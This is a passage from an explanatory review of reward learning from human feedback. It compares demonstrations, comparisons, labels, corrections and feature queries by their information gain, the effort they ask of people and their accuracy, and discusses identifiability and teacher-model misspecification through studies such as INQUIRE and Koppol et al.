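5. It divides each of those gains by the logarithm of the type's cost and asks the question with the highest result.
6. It adds the answer to all the earlier ones and adjusts every weight vector to make the whole set of answers more likely.

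All four query types use the same exponentiated rewards and differ only in how they combine them, so adding a type takes little extra computation.

They tested the learner in four simulated domains. In the first, it had to estimate a hidden list of eight weights directly. In the second, which also had eight weights, it steered a simple system that moves according to linear equations. The other two domains had four weights each, and their tasks were landing a spacecraft upright on a pad and placing toppings evenly on the left half of a pizza. Each run had 20 questions. The estimation domain has no states, but in the other three, every question started from the same state in one condition, and the state changed each time in another.

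With equal costs, the learner asked for one demonstration and then almost entirely for comparisons in the three domains that allowed demonstrations, though in the spacecraft task it sometimes went back to demonstrations. In the estimation domain, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then turned to comparisons. With the assigned costs of 20, 15, 10 and 5, it asked for more labels, sometimes at the start and sometimes throughout the run.

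The baselines were DemPref, which asked for three demonstrations and then comparisons, and learners restricted to one query type. Averaged over the domains, INQUIRE learned the most accurate weights and produced the best behaviour. Its lead was clearest when every query started from the same state, because repeated demonstrations were then nearly identical and a learner restricted to demonstrations could learn little more from them. When INQUIRE took the assigned costs into account, it also achieved the best average trade-off between accuracy and total cost.

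These results are stronger evidence for mixing query types than for having the learner calculate the mixture. The DemPref baseline chose its comparisons by volume removal, which can rate a question with two identical options as ideal, while INQUIRE used information gain. Part of INQUIRE's lead over DemPref may therefore come from choosing better comparisons. INQUIRE also mostly settled on one demonstration followed by comparisons, so a fixed rule that used this order and chose comparisons by information gain might have done about as well, but none of the baselines used such a rule.

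The run of corrections in the estimation domain is also hard to generalise from. A "trajectory" there is just a list of weights, so a teacher who corrects it returns a better list of weights. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded demonstrations from this domain because they would have revealed the answer, and a correction reveals part of it. The formula may also have contributed to the run because, as described earlier, its probabilities for the replies to a correction don't add up to 1. In the route example, the formula as printed gives a correction of A a value of 0.21 bits, almost as much as a demonstration, but rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 reduces this to 0.05.

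Unlike real teachers, INQUIRE's simulated teachers also always gave the best answer they could find, and the learner assumed the same β of 20 for every query type. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a mistake depends on the query type. A clumsy demonstration may still be good enough to learn from, but a mistaken yes or no gives the learner the opposite of the intended answer.

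Callaghan later ran simulations in which a learner that chose its own query types had no clear advantage. The learner and the simulated teacher could each represent preferences in three ways, which gives nine combinations. The first used only weights on features. The second added a target value for each feature, such as a preferred distance between toppings. The third used a coarse grid of possible values. The table shows how closely the final pizza matched the teacher's ideal after 20 questions when both used the same representation, with a perfect match scoring about 1.

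| Representation used by both | Demonstrations only | Comparisons only | Learner chooses the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.999 |
| Grid of values | 0.999 | 0.695 | 0.999 |
| Weights and target values | 0.998 | 0.839 | 0.926 |

Demonstrations alone did better than letting the learner choose in six of the nine combinations, equally well in two and worse in one. Each figure is an average of only ten sessions, and the results varied a lot between sessions, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, the learner could have chosen demonstrations every time, so when it did worse, the questions it rated as more informative were less useful for making the pizza.

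The simulations show that a high expected information gain doesn't guarantee better behaviour. But Callaghan doesn't conclude that robots should ask only for demonstrations, because the simulated teacher gave near-perfect ones without any effort or frustration.

They also show how much the choice of type can depend on programming details. In the spacecraft task, the learner asked almost exclusively for demonstrations when the program generated new trajectories as needed. When the program drew them from a stored set of 2,200, which is much faster, the learner asked for a wider variety of types but learned less well. Callaghan used the stored set in a study with 11 people, where the learner chose all the query types. That study compared ways of representing the reward and had no group with a fixed query type, so it can't show whether people are better off when the learner chooses.

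### Learning from several types at once

A learner gains from having several query types only if they make up for each other's weaknesses. *MAVRL* (2026) illustrates this in a grid world. Demonstrations gave the learner confident estimates along the expert's path but little information about the rest of the grid. Comparisons covered more of the grid but could lead the learner to overrate squares that many trajectories pass through on the way to the goal. Ratings identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings. When the teacher could stop the robot, the learner found out which areas to avoid but not where to go. With all four types, it closely recovered the original reward.

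Larger tests are less encouraging. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The six types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, "descriptions" (a score for a whole group of similar situations) and comparisons between two such groups. For each type, they trained a separate reward model on 10,000 items of feedback, then trained a program to maximise the learned reward.

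No query type was best on every task. The two kinds of description generally gave the best results, but demonstrations were best for a swimming robot, and other types often matched or beat comparisons. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became noticeably less accurate, while those learned from descriptions lost less accuracy. The descriptions had a built-in advantage, because the program calculated each score by averaging the true rewards within the group. A person would have to estimate the average value of a collection of robot poses, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such answers is difficult.

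The simplest way to combine the query types was to average the six learned rewards. Another version gave less weight to models whose predictions were more uncertain. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the combination did as well as the best single type. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that leaving some types out works better than using all six.

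This experiment compared query types on fixed sets of data, so the learner never chose what to ask. The results still matter for a learner that does choose, because they show that extra query types can dilute good information as well as add to it. The accuracy of a learned reward was also a poor predictor of the resulting behaviour. In one environment, a simulated humanoid, programs using learned rewards that correlated only weakly with the true reward performed nearly as well as an expert. A learner that selects questions only to learn the reward accurately may therefore spend effort on details that don't affect its behaviour.

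### When the teacher picks the type

So far the learner has decided what kind of answer it gets. In practice a person watching a robot may be able to push it, switch it off or say something, and which of these they do can itself be evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this decision the meta-choice. They model it as a Boltzmann-rational choice between types, made before the choice of a particular answer:

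$$P(C_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}[r(\xi) \mid C_i]\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}[r(\xi) \mid C_j]\right)}$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of answers that type $i$ offers, and the expected value is the average reward that the teacher would get by using that type. $\beta_0$ measures how carefully the teacher picks between types. The learner calculates the probability of the teacher's actual answer by multiplying the probability that the teacher picks that answer's type by the usual probability of the answer within the type.

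Suppose the robot is about to cross the rug (A). The teacher can use either the off switch, which offers a choice between A and staying put (D), or a nudge, which offers a choice between A and the edge (C). The teacher presses the switch. If the learner treats the switch as the teacher's only option, the posterior is 15% for "Speed", 49% for "Off the rug" and 37% for "Compromise".

But a teacher with the "Compromise" reward had a much better option, since the edge is worth 3 to them and staying put is worth only 1. With $\beta_0$ also at ln 2, they would have used the switch rather than the nudge 25% of the time, compared with 61% for a teacher with the "Off the rug" reward and 49% for one with "Speed". Including these probabilities in the update lowers "Compromise" to 20% and raises "Off the rug" to 65%.

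In the lava test described earlier, Jeon and colleagues also tried a layout in which correcting the robot was the sensible choice. A learner that considered the unused off switch could infer that reaching the goal mattered, since a teacher who didn't care about the goal could have stopped the robot. In both layouts, this learner ended with lower regret than one that ignored the unused options, and its advantage grew as the teacher became more careful about which type of feedback to use.

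The learner usually won't know $\beta_0$, but a wrong value made its beliefs only slightly worse when the simulated teacher picked types with at least moderate care. The learner did worse with teachers who picked at random, so Jeon and colleagues suggest ignoring the meta-choice for people who seem to pick types badly.

Effort complicates the inference. Someone may press the switch because the arm is too heavy to push, and a learner that ignores effort will treat a preference for less work as a preference about the rug. The learner could add the effort each type requires to the formula, but it would then have to estimate that effort for each person.

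A learner that chooses the query type avoids this problem but loses the evidence that raised "Off the rug" from 49% to 65% in the example.

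## Which questions people answer easily and well

Asking people for demonstrations, comparisons or labels makes sense only if they can provide them without too much effort or too many mistakes. Researchers have mostly assumed which types of question people can answer easily and well. According to Metz and colleagues, comparisons are popular because researchers assume that people find them easier than absolute scores. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) predicts that demonstrations and descriptions take the most mental effort. The few studies that have tested such assumptions on people only partly support them.

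### What people ask, and what they like to be asked

In the experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz described earlier, the 12 people learning tasks from videos asked about 41 questions each. 82% were about features, 14% asked for a label and 4% asked for a demonstration. About four in five questions could be answered with yes or no. People had little reason to request demonstrations, since they had already seen two and could replay the videos as often as they liked.

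Cakmak and Thomaz suspected that the questions people tend to ask would be easy for them to answer. In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon by moving its arm. After two demonstrations of a skill, Simon asked two questions about it. For pouring cereal, it performed the movement and asked whether that was right (a label query). For salting a salad, it moved its hand to a new starting position and asked the person to continue from there (a demonstration query). For pouring soda, it asked feature questions, including the one about pouring height mentioned earlier. At the end, people chose the best and worst types of question.

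| Query type | Votes for smartest | Votes for least smart | Votes for easiest | Votes for hardest | Mean time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 3.3 s |
| Demonstration | 2 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 24.1 s |
| Feature | 13 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.2 s |

The ranking by smartness was statistically significant, but the ranking by ease was not (p = 0.21). When asked which questions were most informative to the robot, people split almost evenly, partly because they understood "informative" differently.

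The average time for feature questions is high because a few people didn't understand them and the experimenter had to repeat them. Without those cases, it falls to 4.1 seconds, close to the time for a label. But a robot in someone's home would also have to repeat itself, so the extra time is a real drawback of asking about features. Short answers can also leave out something the robot needs to know. One participant said yes to a question and later explained that the answer held only for a full box of cereal.

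Cakmak and Thomaz wrote Simon's questions in advance and used each query type with only one skill. The votes could therefore reflect the six particular questions, or a difference between pouring soda and pouring cereal. Simon's feature questions were also well designed, and Cakmak and Thomaz acknowledge that these are the hardest kind for a robot to generate in a form people can understand. A robot that wrote its own might get fewer votes for smartness.

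### Counting the time spent watching

The answer times leave out the time Simon took to ask. A label query took 14.1 seconds to ask because the robot had to perform the whole movement first. A feature query took 9.6 seconds and a demonstration query 7.4. A demonstration query took about seven times as long to answer as a label query, but only 1.8 times as long when the asking time is included.

This can change which question makes the best use of a teacher's time. The table combines Cakmak and Thomaz's times with the information each question gives at the start of the four-route example.

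| Question | Bits | Bits per minute of answering | Bits per minute, including asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.218 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Label on A | 0.116 | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| "Does the rug matter?", one error in ten | 0.479 | 4.01 | 1.72 |

If only the answering time counts, the label gives almost four times as much information per minute as the demonstration. If the teacher has to stand and watch the robot, the two are about equal. The feature question gives the most information per minute in both cases, but only if people answer it as reliably as the example assumes.

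### Four kinds of question in two tasks

Koppol and colleagues ran a larger study, with 144 people recruited online. Half worked with a simulated lunar lander and the other half with captions for photographs. Each person answered five questions from each of the four archetypes.

| Archetype | Lunar lander | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Land the craft using the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
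| Categorizing | Thumbs up or down for one flight | Thumbs up or down for one caption |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two flights | Pick the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a flight | Mark the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption |

In both tasks, Evaluating took people the longest, and they rated it the most mentally demanding, most frustrating and hardest to use. This is strong evidence against asking people to mark the best part of something. It is much weaker evidence against asking for corrections, which Koppol and colleagues put in the same archetype but didn't test. Pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop may be far easier than using a slider to find the best few seconds of a flight.

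Demonstrations were among the least demanding queries despite their huge choice space. In the lander task, people also answered them faster than comparisons and felt more confident about their answers.

People found comparisons harder than their reputation suggests. In the lander task, they rated comparisons as more demanding than labels and took longer to answer them, probably in part because they had to watch two videos instead of one. White and colleagues likewise found that people considered comparisons more demanding, discouraging and frustrating than ratings.

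The times for demonstrations do not contradict Cakmak and Thomaz's, because the two studies measured different things. Koppol and colleagues started the clock when the video appeared, so their times for labels include watching the flight. Pressing keys is also quicker than guiding a heavy robot arm through a movement.

People's favourite type of question depended on the task. With the lander they preferred demonstrations, then comparisons, labels and marking. With photographs they preferred labels, then comparisons, demonstrations and marking. Effort can't fully explain this, because with the lander people preferred comparisons to labels even though they found comparisons harder. Perhaps they found landing the spacecraft more fun than labelling its behaviour.

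### Why two measures of mental load disagreed

Koppol and colleagues measured mental load by asking people to rate their effort from 1 to 9 and by giving them a second task, pressing a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink. The more a question occupies someone's mind, the more slowly they should notice the change.

People's reaction times didn't match their difficulty ratings. In the lander task, people reacted more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs up or down, although they didn't rate flying as significantly harder. With photographs, they reacted fastest during Evaluating, which they had rated the hardest.

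Koppol and colleagues suggest that time partly explains this. People spent longer on the harder questions, so they had more opportunities to respond to the circle, which may have affected their reaction times. They add that unknown factors may also influence how hard a task feels, and that earlier research found the same kind of disagreement.

Another possible explanation for the lander result is that flying a lander requires continuously watching the screen and pressing keys, while someone watching a video can glance at the circle at almost any time. If so, the reaction test measures how easily a person can be interrupted, which matters if they have to answer while cooking or driving. For a teacher with nothing else to do, the effort ratings are probably a better guide to how many questions they will put up with.

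### How often the robot asks

The number of questions and their timing also matter. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people used paper shapes to teach the robot Simon simple concepts. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square. When Simon asked no questions, only six people taught it the exact concept. People generally preferred the versions that asked questions.

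But people felt less in control when Simon asked a question after every example. In one compromise, Simon decided when to ask, and in another, it waited for the teacher to invite a question. Two thirds of the participants preferred to invite the questions. Participants also left some questions unanswered. When Simon decided when to ask, most of the questions they ignored would have taught it nothing. A fixed penalty per question captures none of this, and a learner that assumes every question will be answered will overestimate how much it can learn.

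### Easy questions can still get wrong answers

Koppol and colleagues asked people how confident they were but didn't check whether their answers were right. To count errors directly, a researcher has to know the teacher's reward function. Ghosal and colleagues therefore gave seven people a set of reward functions, each a list of points for squares of different colours, and collected 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons from each person. The comparisons were nearly perfect, but the demonstrations were much less reliable.

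The demonstrations in this study were deliberately difficult. People steered a dot that moved six times a second and kept sliding in the same direction if they didn't press a key in time. When comparing routes, they had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour. The study shows that a person's accuracy can differ greatly between query types, but people might do as well at demonstrations as at comparisons if the dot moved more slowly.

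Even with a known reward, it isn't always clear which answers are errors. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them still picked the clip with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. A simulated teacher would never do this. But if the aim is to learn what people like, the volunteers' answers may be more accurate than the reward function.

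The wording of the question affects the answers too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* had people compare clips under a fixed reward function. Showing them each clip's partial return or regret, or training them to judge by one of these, brought their choices close to the preference model based on that measure. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but only in some settings. In a follow-up, people trained on one task didn't apply the method to a new one, perhaps because they were tired. The error rate measured for comparisons therefore depends partly on the interface and instructions used.

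### Ratings and comparisons from the same people

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can measure whether people agree. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected ratings and comparisons of the same items from the same people. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They first rated each painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings, with ties allowed.

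To compare the two kinds of answer fairly, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a 4 and a 3 became a win for the first painting. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 28.7% when the comparisons were derived from their ratings. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was also higher for direct comparisons (0.37) than for ratings (0.31), though neither score is high.

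Comparisons also took the experts far more time, about 108 hours in total versus 7 for the ratings. A single comparison did not take much longer than a rating, but 50 paintings form 1,225 pairs, and the experts judged half of them.

The extra hours spent on comparisons brought less benefit than one might expect. One expert's comparisons, which took about seven hours, produced rankings that correlated 0.86 on average with those from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half altogether and correlated 0.91 with the full panel's ratings. The two correlations use different reference rankings, so they can only be compared roughly. Fewer comparisons might also have been enough, because in a test with an AI model's judgements, the rankings stopped improving well before the number of pairs reached the number the experts judged.

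The experts had already seen every painting when they began the comparisons, which may have made those answers more consistent. Part of the advantage of comparisons also comes from cancelling differences between people's average ratings, which were 2.30 for one expert and 3.65 for another. Such differences would not matter to a robot with only one teacher.

### Agreement among people who judge language models

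Most of the recent data come from people judging the answers of language models. Agreement on comparisons varies widely:

- **About 63%:** Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared one rater's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half marks when only one side said "equal".
- **71%:** in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed more about law than about the arts.
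- **Nearly 80%:** *TaP* (2025) reports this figure for a sample of 300 pairs.

Much of the disagreement is about pairs that are hard to rank. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a side. When both picked a side, the average kappa was 0.68. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for conversations about dementia care, rising to 0.78 when one system was clearly better. Mistakes about nearly equal options do little harm if the learner's model of the teacher accounts for them, as the Boltzmann model does.

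Two people may also disagree because they want different things, which isn't an error. A researcher can avoid this problem by asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

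If people make independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair, a repeat rate of 68% means that 80% of the time they pick the answer they really prefer, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The true accuracy would be higher if some people had changed their minds between the two answers. In the four-route example, a teacher with the "Speed" reward also picks A over B 80% of the time.

Findings on how consistently people rate answers are harder to reconcile. Bansal and colleagues found that a rater's score differed from the average of three others by about one point on a seven-point scale. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.97. Correlations tend to be high when some answers are obviously much better than others, so this doesn't mean people could rate similar answers as consistently.

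Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. When Bansal and colleagues converted people's ratings into comparisons, the result differed from the direct comparison in 58% of cases. Choosing at random among "first", "second" and "equal" would produce a difference in 67% of cases. But the 58% includes every case where people rated two answers as equal in one format and preferred one in the other, and the contradictory pairs tended to be closer in quality. In some examples, people gave the more detailed answer a higher rating but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

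This inconsistency matters less when a learner can pool many answers. In one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), scores calculated from people's comparisons correlated at 0.85 with experts' direct scores. A robot that asks one person 20 questions can't average out the inconsistency as easily.

### What each question should cost

The effort values INQUIRE assigns to queries, which rise from labels to comparisons, corrections and then demonstrations, are only partly realistic. The data support giving labels the lowest value, and giving comparisons a higher one when the teacher has to watch two videos. With captions, which people can read at a glance, the difference in effort between comparisons and labels wasn't significant.

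Rating demonstrations as high-effort is reasonable for a robot arm that the teacher moves by hand, but not for the lander, where people found demonstrations quicker than comparisons. None of these studies measured how much effort a correction takes relative to the other query types. Feature questions, which INQUIRE doesn't use, should probably have a slightly higher effort rating than labels to allow for misunderstandings. A designer would do better to time a few people on the actual task than to copy effort ratings from another task.

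Accuracy should be measured separately from effort, because low effort can't make up for answers that are usually wrong. Nobody has yet compared all the main query types on both effort and accuracy with the same people and the same task. Ghosal and colleagues came closest, but they tested only two types and left the teacher's effort out of their calculations.

The missing experiment would have each person answer demonstration, comparison, label, correction and feature queries about one robot task, in varying order. The robot would choose the questions, and the researchers would record the total time, including the time spent watching. In one half, people would work from a reward function they had been given, so the researchers could count mistakes. In the other half, they would use their own preferences and answer some questions again a few days later. The researchers could then compare the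 quality of the reward functions the robot learned from each query type after, say, ten minutes of a person's time.

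## Whether answers can determine the reward

Even unlimited answers of one type may not determine the reward function, because several reward functions can predict exactly the same answers. A reward function is identifiable from a type of answer if unlimited answers of that type would fit only that function. If they would fit several functions, it is only partially identifiable.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out these groups of rewards for the main types of answer. They assume unlimited data and a correct model of the teacher, so their results are limits on what any learner could achieve. They also ask whether the leftover ambiguity matters, since it is harmless if every reward in the group leads to the same behaviour.

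### What unlimited answers leave open

The "Compromise" reward scores routes A, B, C and D at 1, 2, 3 and 1. The last column of the table gives another set of scores that would produce the same answers.

| Teacher's answers | What the learner can find out | Scores it can't tell from 1, 2, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free demonstrations | The best route | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| Error-free comparisons | The order of the routes | 1, 2, 30, 1 |
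| Boltzmann demonstrations, β known | The differences between the scores | 11, 12, 13, 11 |
| Boltzmann comparisons, β known | The differences between the scores | 11, 12, 13, 11 |

Oddly, a teacher who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't. Under the Boltzmann model, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake, so their frequency shows how strongly the teacher prefers one option. If the teacher picks A over B with probability $p$, then

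$$r(A) - r(B) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If β is ln 2, a teacher who picks A over B 80% of the time values A 2 points more than B. If C is worth 3 and B is worth 2, the teacher mistakenly picks B one time in three. If C is worth 30, the teacher makes that mistake about once in 268 million comparisons. An error-free teacher picks C every time in both cases, so we can't tell from those choices whether C is worth 3 or 30.

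This works only if the mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the teacher instead presses the wrong button one time in ten. They will pick C over B 90% of the time whether C is worth 3 or 30, and a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise will conclude in both cases that C is 3.2 points better. The learner also has to know β, since doubling β changes the answers in the same way as doubling the reward. It needs many answers too. After 100 repeats of one comparison, an observed rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.4 points.

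Comparing single steps could in theory determine even the absolute level of the reward. In Skalse and colleagues' proof, the teacher compares one step with an empty trajectory, which is worth zero. If the teacher prefers a step onto the rug to the empty trajectory one time in three, the teacher values that step at −1. It is hard to imagine asking a person this question.

### When the ambiguity changes behaviour

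Most of this ambiguity is harmless in the room where the teacher gave the answers, but it can matter if the answers are error-free comparisons and outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot can either take B or attempt the edge route (C), which works one time in four and otherwise leaves the robot stuck with a score of 1. The attempt is worth 1.5 on average if C scores 3 and 8.25 if C scores 30. The robot should risk it only in the second case, but error-free comparisons can't distinguish the two cases because the order of the routes is the same in both.

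The robot has more trouble in a new room. If a sofa blocks the edge of the rug there, a robot trained only on error-free demonstrations has learned that C was best, but not whether A or B is second best. The "Compromise" reward favours B, while the alternative in the table favours A.

Some ambiguity in the reward is harmless even when the reward is used in a new room. Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where Φ can be any function of the state. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 on one square and 0 everywhere else. Entering the square then adds 9 points. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10 points, which is worth 9 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. Boltzmann demonstrations can't reveal this change, but it doesn't alter the best behaviour in any room as long as the discount factor stays the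 same.

Uncertain outcomes create a more dangerous ambiguity. Suppose that the robot lands on the rug half the time when it tries to step beside it. One reward function gives −2 for landing on the rug and 0 for landing on the floor, and another gives 0 for the rug and −2 for the floor. The step is worth −1 on average under both, so the robot can't tell them apart from demonstrations. It can use comparisons instead, because the teacher sees where the robot landed.

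If the robot gets better wheels and slips only one time in ten, the step is worth −0.2 under the first function and −1.8 under the second. A reward of −14.75 for the rug and 12.75 for the floor would also fit the original demonstrations, and would make the step worth +10 with the new wheels. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the outcomes change, the demonstrations place no limit on what the step is worth. This particular ambiguity arises when the reward depends on where each step leads, and disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

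Collecting answers in several environments can resolve ambiguity about the reward, as it can with demonstrations, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that this is sometimes the only way.

### Reward or irrationality

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the teacher turns a reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into behaviour. The learner observes only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p.

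Any reward function will fit if the planner is strange enough. Suppose a teacher always crosses the rug (A). Here are four explanations:

- They want to reach the door quickly and plan well.
- They want the opposite of "Speed", and always choose the option that is worst for them.
- They don't want anything, and cross the rug out of habit.
- They want to do exactly what they do, for its own sake.

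Watching the teacher in more rooms won't help the robot tell which explanation is right, because each can be extended to cover whatever the teacher does there. A robot that picks the wrong explanation could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the teacher's behaviour.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Once a program describes the behaviour, expressing "they do this out of habit" takes very little extra code. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise it also takes little code, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue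 that the sensible explanation is longer, because it has to include each of the person's biases and its strength. For example, it would have to account for why seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

That last argument is the weakest. The sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and the "habit" version would then be slightly longer. The same argument also seems to count against physics, since a law that lists everything that happens would explain the history of the universe. But these objections don't rule out the reversed explanation, which is only a few symbols longer than the sensible one.

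Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs some assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which it can't get from observation. They suggest that looking inside the planner might help. In their example, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want the money and think her cards are strong, or she may want her opponent Bob to win and think, from his confidence, that he will. She would reach the same decision through different calculations.

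Answers are a kind of behaviour, so they can't determine the reward without some assumption about how the teacher chooses them. A teacher who always picks the route they like less gives the same answers as an honest teacher with the opposite reward. The mild assumption that people usually pick what they prefer rules this case out. More ordinary biases are harder to deal with in practice. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that has no model of overoptimistic planning can't infer whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later.

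Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from simulated demonstrators. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the person is close to optimal or the learner knows the true reward for some tasks. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's planning. Learning the bias helped somewhat, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of correcting for the bias.

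A bias that the learner already understands can help it infer the reward. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two prizes they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize they value more, which does reveal it.

### Wrong about the teacher's options

A learner may understand how a person chooses but be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping kept them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy wrapping and high prices.

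Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of error in four simulated grid worlds of 20 × 20 squares, each with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration among the options they had. The robot interpreted the demonstration as a choice from a different set of options, then acted on what it had learned. They tested 24 cases for each type of error. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that used the person's real options, so a negative number means the error happened to help.

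| Could the person give the best demonstration? | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the robot usually behaved just as well despite the error. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. One case had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the average.

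These disasters happen when the person's best available option is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had. Suppose a teacher with the "Compromise" reward can only cross the rug (A) or leave the robot where it is (D), and shows A. If the robot knows these were the only options, its probability for "Compromise" falls only from 33% to 31%. If it assumes the options were A, B and C, the probability falls to 16%, because a teacher with that reward would rarely choose A when B and C were available.

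Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, because assuming too many did less harm on average. This doesn't always help much. In this example, "Compromise" still falls to 17% if the learner assumes that all four routes were available. The grid-world results also come from options drawn at random, whereas people leave out options for reasons. In a more realistic test, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean that every route had to end there, and never considered a route that avoided the lava altogether. This small misunderstanding led to a regret of 0.67.

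### Measuring β for each type of answer

The rationality coefficient, β, is easier to check, because a researcher can give people a reward function and see how often they follow it. Ghosal and colleagues choose the β that makes the person's answers most probable. For example, if someone told to follow "Speed" picks A over B 80 times out of 100, the estimate is ln 2. If they picked A every time, the estimate would be infinite, so a designer should cap it or ask some harder questions.

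Ghosal and colleagues simulated a learner in 10 × 10 grid worlds with four colours of square. The learner estimated β from 20 answers and then had to learn a new reward from five. A regret of 0 meant perfect behaviour, and 1 meant behaviour no better than random. When the teacher was very noisy, a learner that estimated β did almost as well as one that knew the true value, and much better than one that assumed β was 1.

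Estimating β also helped with some teachers who didn't follow the Boltzmann model. When the teacher was both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments of a trajectory, regret from demonstrations was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with an estimated β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. A lower β makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from the demonstrations, which limits the errors caused by a wrong model of the teacher. Estimating β didn't help when the teacher was too optimistic about what would happen. For some strong biases, every candidate reward explained the demonstrations about equally well, so a better β couldn't help identify the correct one.

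In the study with seven people described earlier, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth. The estimate significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people had answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the learner chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, so the benefit might be smaller on an ordinary task.

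A wrong β can also make the learner ask the wrong type of question. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative type when the teacher was reliable, and comparisons were when the teacher was unreliable, even if β was the same for both types. The same reversal occurs with the four routes. With β at ln 2, a demonstration gives 0.218 bits and the best comparison gives 0.204. With β half as large, the demonstration gives 0.056 bits and the comparison gives 0.059. An unreliable teacher who can show any route often shows one that reveals little about the reward, but the learner can leave such routes out of a comparison. This is a reason to doubt the rule of always starting with demonstrations.

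### Whether the Boltzmann model is good enough

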